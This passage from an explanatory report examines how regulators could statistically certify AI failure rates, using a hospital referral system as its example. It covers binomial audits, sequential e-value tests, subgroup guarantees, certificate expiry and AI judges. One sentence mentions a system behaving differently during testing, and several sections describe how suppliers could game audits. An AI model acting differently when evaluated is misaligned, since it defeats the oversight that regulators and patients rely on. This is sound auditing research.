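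Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the true value on all six. Exact Count did not finish on a seventh, or on any of the five networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. RoMA produced estimates for those in under 16 minutes each, but nobody knows how accurate those estimates are.

The six networks also failed far more often than any safety regulator would accept, with true failure probabilities between 11% and 95%. For the best network, the true figure was 10.6% and RoMA's estimate was 9.6%. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at that failure rate, but it is ten million times the target in the braking example. When failures are this common, a tester could count them among a few thousand variations without assuming a bell curve. That assumption is worth making only for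 rare failures, which the comparison does not test.

### Language models and repeated inputs

Levy and colleagues also tried RoMA on two versions of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, which they used to label film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with others of similar meaning, the confidence values followed a bell curve for 82% of the sentences on one version and 75% on the other. When they added typing errors instead, the values did not follow a bell curve even after the transformation.

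RoMA's estimates for typing errors were still good. It calculated that the two versions would keep the right label 94.44% and 93.94% of the time, and an exhaustive check gave 94.61% and 93.84%. But the formal guarantee requires results that fit a bell curve, and these did not. Levy and Perl suggest either checking every possible variation, which is feasible only for small ranges, or switching to a similar kind of variation whose results do fit. The second option would undermine their own first stage. If the authority has decided that the referral system must withstand typing errors, the supplier should not be able to test synonyms instead just because the statistics are easier.

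RoMA never gives the system the same input twice, so it cannot separate run-to-run variation from sensitivity to wording. It also needs the system's confidence in each label, which a supplier that rents a language model may be unable to get.

### A failure rate with an expiry date

The other proposal is to measure how often the AI system as a whole fails in ordinary use. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) defines a "conformance claim" that a supplier would file with a regulator. For the referral system, it might read: "Version 3.1, with its filed prompt and settings, gives fewer than 5% of letters a score more than 10 points from the panel's. This holds for the filed mix of letters, with 97.5% confidence, for the next 20,000 letters. If the claim lapses, doctors will sort the letters."

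This claim covers all six parts of a limit and adds an expiry point and a fallback. Run-to-run variation counts as a failure only when it moves a score more than 10 points from the panel's. If the panel gives a letter 70 and the system alternates between 61 and 79, the system never fails, but the patient's place in the queue still depends on chance. A regulator who wants to prevent this would also need to set a repeatability limit.

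The auditor checks the claim with an exact binomial test. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the $n$ trials are independent, the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures is

$$P(K\le k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

The auditor sets $p$ to the threshold and finds the largest $k$ for which this probability is no more than the permitted error. deVadoss's running example has a threshold of 5%, 400 trials, and a permitted error of 2.5%. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 1.9% chance of producing 11 failures or fewer and a 3.6% chance of producing 12 or fewer. A system therefore passes if it fails in at most 11 trials, or 2.75% of them.

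| True failure rate | Chance of passing with at most 11 failures in 400 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 89% |
| 3% | 46% |
| 4% | 12% |
| 5% | 1.9% |
| 6% | 0.2% |

A system with a true failure rate of 4% meets the limit but will usually fail the test, so its supplier would have to pay for a larger test.

Failing the test does not prove that a system breaches the limit. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is above 5%, an authority would need at least 30 failures in 400 trials. A result of 12 to 29 failures proves neither compliance nor a breach, so the law must assign the burden of proof. Proving a breach is much harder when failures are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a test finds no failures, the exact method gives a lower bound of zero. An authority that had to prove a breach before withdrawing a certificate could not do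 so with that result.

A system that behaves differently during testing undermines any certificate of its failure rate, so deVadoss proposes drawing the audit sample from real use.

### Misdeclared input mixes

A supplier can make a poor system pass by describing its work as easier than it is. Suppose half the hospital's letters are simple and half are complex, and the system fails on 2% of the simple ones and 10% of the complex ones. Its true failure rate is 6%, so it has a 0.2% chance of passing. If the supplier declares that 90% of letters are simple and the auditor samples accordingly, the expected failure rate in the sample falls to 2.8% and the system has a better than even chance of passing.

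To discourage this, deVadoss would compare the declared mix with real use and charge the supplier for the difference. Each real letter adds a penalty

$$S=\sum_j\left(q_j-\mathbf{1}\{j=c\}\right)^2$$

where $q_j$ is the declared share of type $j$, and the second term is 1 for the letter's actual type $c$ and 0 for the others. With the honest declaration of 50% and 50%, every letter adds 0.5. With the false declaration of 90% and 10%, a simple letter adds only 0.02 but a complex one adds 1.62, so the average rises to 0.82. The honest declaration always has the lowest expected penalty.

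The regulator multiplies the penalty by a weight. If certification is worth 1 unit to the supplier, a weight of 1 makes this lie cost 0.32 units more than honesty. The lie also raises the chance of certification by more than 0.5, so the supplier still gains by lying. A weight of 2 would deter this lie, but no finite weight deters every small lie, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the chance of passing generally rises in proportion to it. Moving the declared mix by one percentage point, for example, costs the supplier almost nothing.

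In a simulation of 500 systems, each facing eight types of case, 421 had true failure rates above 5%. When suppliers honestly declared their mix of cases, those 421 systems had an average 0.2% chance of passing. When suppliers could declare any mix they liked, the chance rose to 46%. A penalty weight of 5 reduced it to about 1%, and a weight of 10 brought it back to 0.2%. The simulated suppliers calculated their best strategy perfectly, so these weights are not a guide to setting real fines.

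Applying the penalty requires someone to see the real inputs and sort them into types. A hospital's log would make that possible, but the choice of types matters. If the filing sorts letters by medical specialty but the system fails more often on handwritten letters, a supplier could declare the specialties honestly and still choose typed letters for the audit.

### Re-testing until the system passes

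A system that loses its certificate can apply again, and each new test is another chance to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated a series of 24 tests 5,000 times, with 400 trials per test. For each test, the supplier's system had a 70% chance of having a 2% failure rate. Otherwise, its failure rate was exactly 5%, so it should not have passed.

The simulation compared three ways of setting the permitted error. The simplest uses 5% for every test. Halving uses 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The third method, alpha-investing, keeps a running balance of permitted error that falls each time the system fails a test and rises each time it passes.

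| Rule | At least one wrong pass in 24 tests | Good systems that pass | Measured share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 23% | 94% | 1.6% |
| Halving | 1% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% | 2.7% |

Halving protects patients but soon makes even a good system unlikely to be certified. By the tenth test, the system is allowed to fail on at most 4 of the 400 letters, and a good system has only about a 10% chance of meeting that limit. The supplier could restore that chance to about 90% by testing around 1,100 letters, but the simulation does not include this option.

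deVadoss treats the choice between these rules as a policy judgment and does not make it. In this simulation, alpha-investing did worse than the simple 5% rule on all three measures. Its advantage is a guarantee that holds even when most of the systems tested are bad. A supplier who keeps submitting bad systems will run out of permitted error, whereas under the simple rule it can continue until one gets through. If regulators expect mostly good systems, the simple rule with a cap on the number of attempts might serve them just as well.

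If an auditor checks the results after every letter during a test and stops as soon as they look good enough, the chance of a wrong pass rises. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes audits based on e-values, which limit that chance no matter when the auditor stops.

A simple e-value works like a bet that the system's failure rate is below 5%. The auditor starts with £1, multiplies it by 0.98/0.95 after each success and by 0.02/0.05 after each failure, and passes the system if the total reaches £40. If the true rate is 5%, the total stays at £1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching £40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A system with no failures would pass after 119 letters. A system with a true rate of 2% would need about 300 on average, while the fixed test needs 400.

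### Guarantees for small groups

An overall failure rate can hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. Suppose 1% of letters concern a rare disease and the system fails on 15% of them, three times the 5% limit, but on only 2% of the others. The overall rate is 2.13%, and deVadoss calculates that the system passes the 400-trial audit with a probability of 0.85. Increasing the audit to 1,600 trials makes the system almost certain to pass, because its overall rate is below the limit.

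A 400-letter audit would include about four letters on the rare disease. Even if the system got all four right, the auditor could say with 97.5% confidence only that its failure rate on such letters is below about 60%. To give a separate guarantee for these letters, the auditor would need 312 of them if a system with a 2% failure rate is to have an 80% chance of passing. A random sample would need about 31,200 letters to include that many.

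That figure overstates the work if software can pick out the rare-disease letters, because the doctors on the panel then need to judge only 312 letters. The figure is realistic if nobody can tell from the letter which patients have the disease. The regulator must also name the groups before the test. If it names 20 and limits the chance of error across all of them to 2.5%, the permitted chance of error for each falls to about 0.1%, and each group needs a larger sample.

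### When a certificate should expire

Certificates can go out of date because the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether language models acting as venture investors favoured founders with particular names or from particular universities. Of the four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available through the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The developers' promised notice periods ranged from nothing to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the developer broke its promise.

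A certificate valid for one year would have outlasted most of these models. Facchini therefore recommends auditing again whenever the model changes and recording the model version with every response. Under a conformance claim, any change to the configuration immediately invalidates the certificate. That rule is clear, but it would require 400 new trials even after a security fix that doesn't affect scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests downgrading a certificate only after a "material" change, but concedes that there is no consensus yet on what should count as material.

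Aviation's rules for software tools offer a way to settle doubtful cases. Under those rules, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a tool loses its approval after a change unless the applicant shows that the change does not matter. The referral system's supplier could, for example, rerun the system on a filed set of letters after the security fix and show that the scores had not changed.

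An expiry date is still useful when nothing has visibly changed, because monitoring is slow to detect a moderate rise in the failure rate. In another simulation by deVadoss, a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to a higher level halfway through 2,000 cases. The monitor always raised an alarm when the rate rose to 20%, after 55 cases on average, but it did so in only 45% of runs when the rate rose to 8%.

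Withdrawing the system also takes up doctors' time, because they then have to sort the letters. A regulator who counted only the system's failures would overlook this and always favour withdrawal. If the system fails on 20% of letters and doctors on 1%, withdrawal prevents an average of 0.19 failures per letter, so it is worthwhile only if a doctor's time on one letter costs less than 19% of the harm from a failure.

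### Who sets the threshold

Both proposals depend on an acceptable failure rate, but neither specifies one. Levy and Perl call for public deliberation on acceptable rates and note that no major jurisdiction has begun it. In the scheme that deVadoss describes, the regulator sets the permitted error and chooses which groups need their own guarantee, but the list of who decides what omits the failure threshold.

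*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an example of such a number from Britain's nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Two thresholds would also suit the referral system better than one. A regulator could refuse any system that fails on more than 5% of letters, accept any that fails on less than 1%, and ask the suppliers of those in between to explain why they cannot do better.

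The same paper describes a European transport principle under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing ones. This avoids setting an arbitrary number, but the result depends on the choice of baseline. If consultants misjudge 3% of letters and tired junior doctors misjudge 8%, a system that misjudges 5% meets the standard only if the junior doctors are the baseline. Developers of the most advanced AI models already use inconsistent baselines for such comparisons.

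### Who judges the failures

The regulator should specify the scoring rule as well as the threshold, because a looser rule lowers the measured failure rate even if the system hasn't changed. Someone independent of the supplier must apply the rule, since deVadoss concedes that a supplier who controls the scoring can defeat the audit.

For urgency scores, marking is automatic once the panel has scored the letters. Summaries are harder, because a doctor has to read each one. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that lets an AI judge mark a large sample after doctors have marked a small one. The small sample shows how often the judge flags bad summaries (the true positive rate, TPR) and good ones (the false positive rate, FPR). The limit on the true failure rate, $\tau$, then becomes a limit on the share that the judge flags:

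$$\tau'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\tau$$

If the judge flags 90% of bad summaries and 5% of good ones, a 5% limit on bad summaries becomes a 9.25% limit on flagged summaries (0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05). Both of the judge's rates are estimates, so the test subtracts a further margin. If doctors marked 400 summaries, of which 20 were bad, and the judge marked 10,000, the system would pass only if the judge flagged fewer than about 7.0% of its 10,000. That corresponds to a true failure rate of about 2.3%, which is stricter than the 2.75% that a test using only the doctors' 400 marks would allow.

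The extra 10,000 marks would therefore make it harder for a good system to pass. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which a judge helps, and this judge does not meet it. A judge that flagged 95% of bad summaries and only 1% of good ones would meet it. Most summaries are good, so even a low false-alarm rate produces enough false alarms to obscure the real failures. Much of the paper's illustration uses a failure limit of 25%, where false alarms matter less. The researchers also warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

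### The cost of evidence about rare failures

Running 400 trials to check a 5% limit is practical, but lower limits require proportionally more. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ trials with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed eight published safety tests, the largest of which had 2,100 questions. Passing all 2,100 would show, at the same confidence level, only that a system's failure rate is below about 1 in 700.

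Kaur also proposes a way to choose how much evidence to require, instead of adopting 95% by custom. Suppose a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to fail on 1% or 0.5% of cases, and considers wrongly approving the worse system 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying the better one. Then 915 trials without a failure justify approval. If the two possible rates are a hundred times lower, approval takes about 92,000 such trials. But even the better system has only a 1% chance of getting through 915 trials without a failure, so in practice the regulator would need a larger test that allows some failures.

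More efficient sampling can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses to one prompt and pause them at intervals. They group the unfinished texts by signals from inside the model, copy those in rare groups, and drop some of those in common groups. They give each text a weight and adjust it so that the final estimate is right on average.

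For one story prompt, a small model produced toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best version of the method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling, but a version with a poor choice of signal needed more than twice as many. Even halving the number of runs does not help much when a test is a thousand times too large. The method also needs access to the model's internal data. It estimates the failure rate for a single prompt, so it could help a supplier estimate how often one letter gets a dangerously low score, but it does not reduce the number of different letters that doctors must judge.

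### Dependence between trials

The binomial test assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of the same letter are not independent. Suppose the system fails every time on 5% of letters, and the auditor reaches 400 trials by running 40 letters ten times each. The system then passes if at most one of the 40 letters is among that 5%, which happens 40% of the time rather than the permitted 2.5%.

Kaur corrects for this with a standard formula. If each letter gets $m$ runs and the correlation between runs of the same letter is $\rho$, then $n$ runs carry about as much information as

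$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 400 runs are worth about 73. Repeated marks from an AI judge have the same weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item carried the information of only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

Published results do not always allow this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that Claude 2, an old model, gave harmful answers to 4 of 328 test prompts. The company sampled five answers per prompt but did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per answer.

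*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes a broader objection. It argues that standard bounds do not hold for AI agents, because each step depends on earlier ones and the same instruction may produce different plans. The dependence between steps is a good reason not to count each step as a trial, but it does not rule out counting whole tasks if the agent starts each one afresh. Tasks can be independent even when the same instruction produces different plans, just as rolls of a die are independent even though their results vary. The objection does apply to an agent that remembers earlier tasks, because one mistake could then cause several more.

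Independence also doesn't make a sample representative. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a proposal for certifying agents that work in several stages, assumes that the failure rates in the audit carry over to real use, and acknowledges that the audit does not test this assumption.

Repeated runs are still useful as a separate measurement. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) combines repeated runs with a calibration set to give each pairing of agent and task a single reliability level. These levels ranged from 66.5% to 96.8% across five models. For the referral system, an auditor could run 400 different letters once each to test the failure rate, then run 50 of them nine more times each to measure how much the scores vary from run to run.
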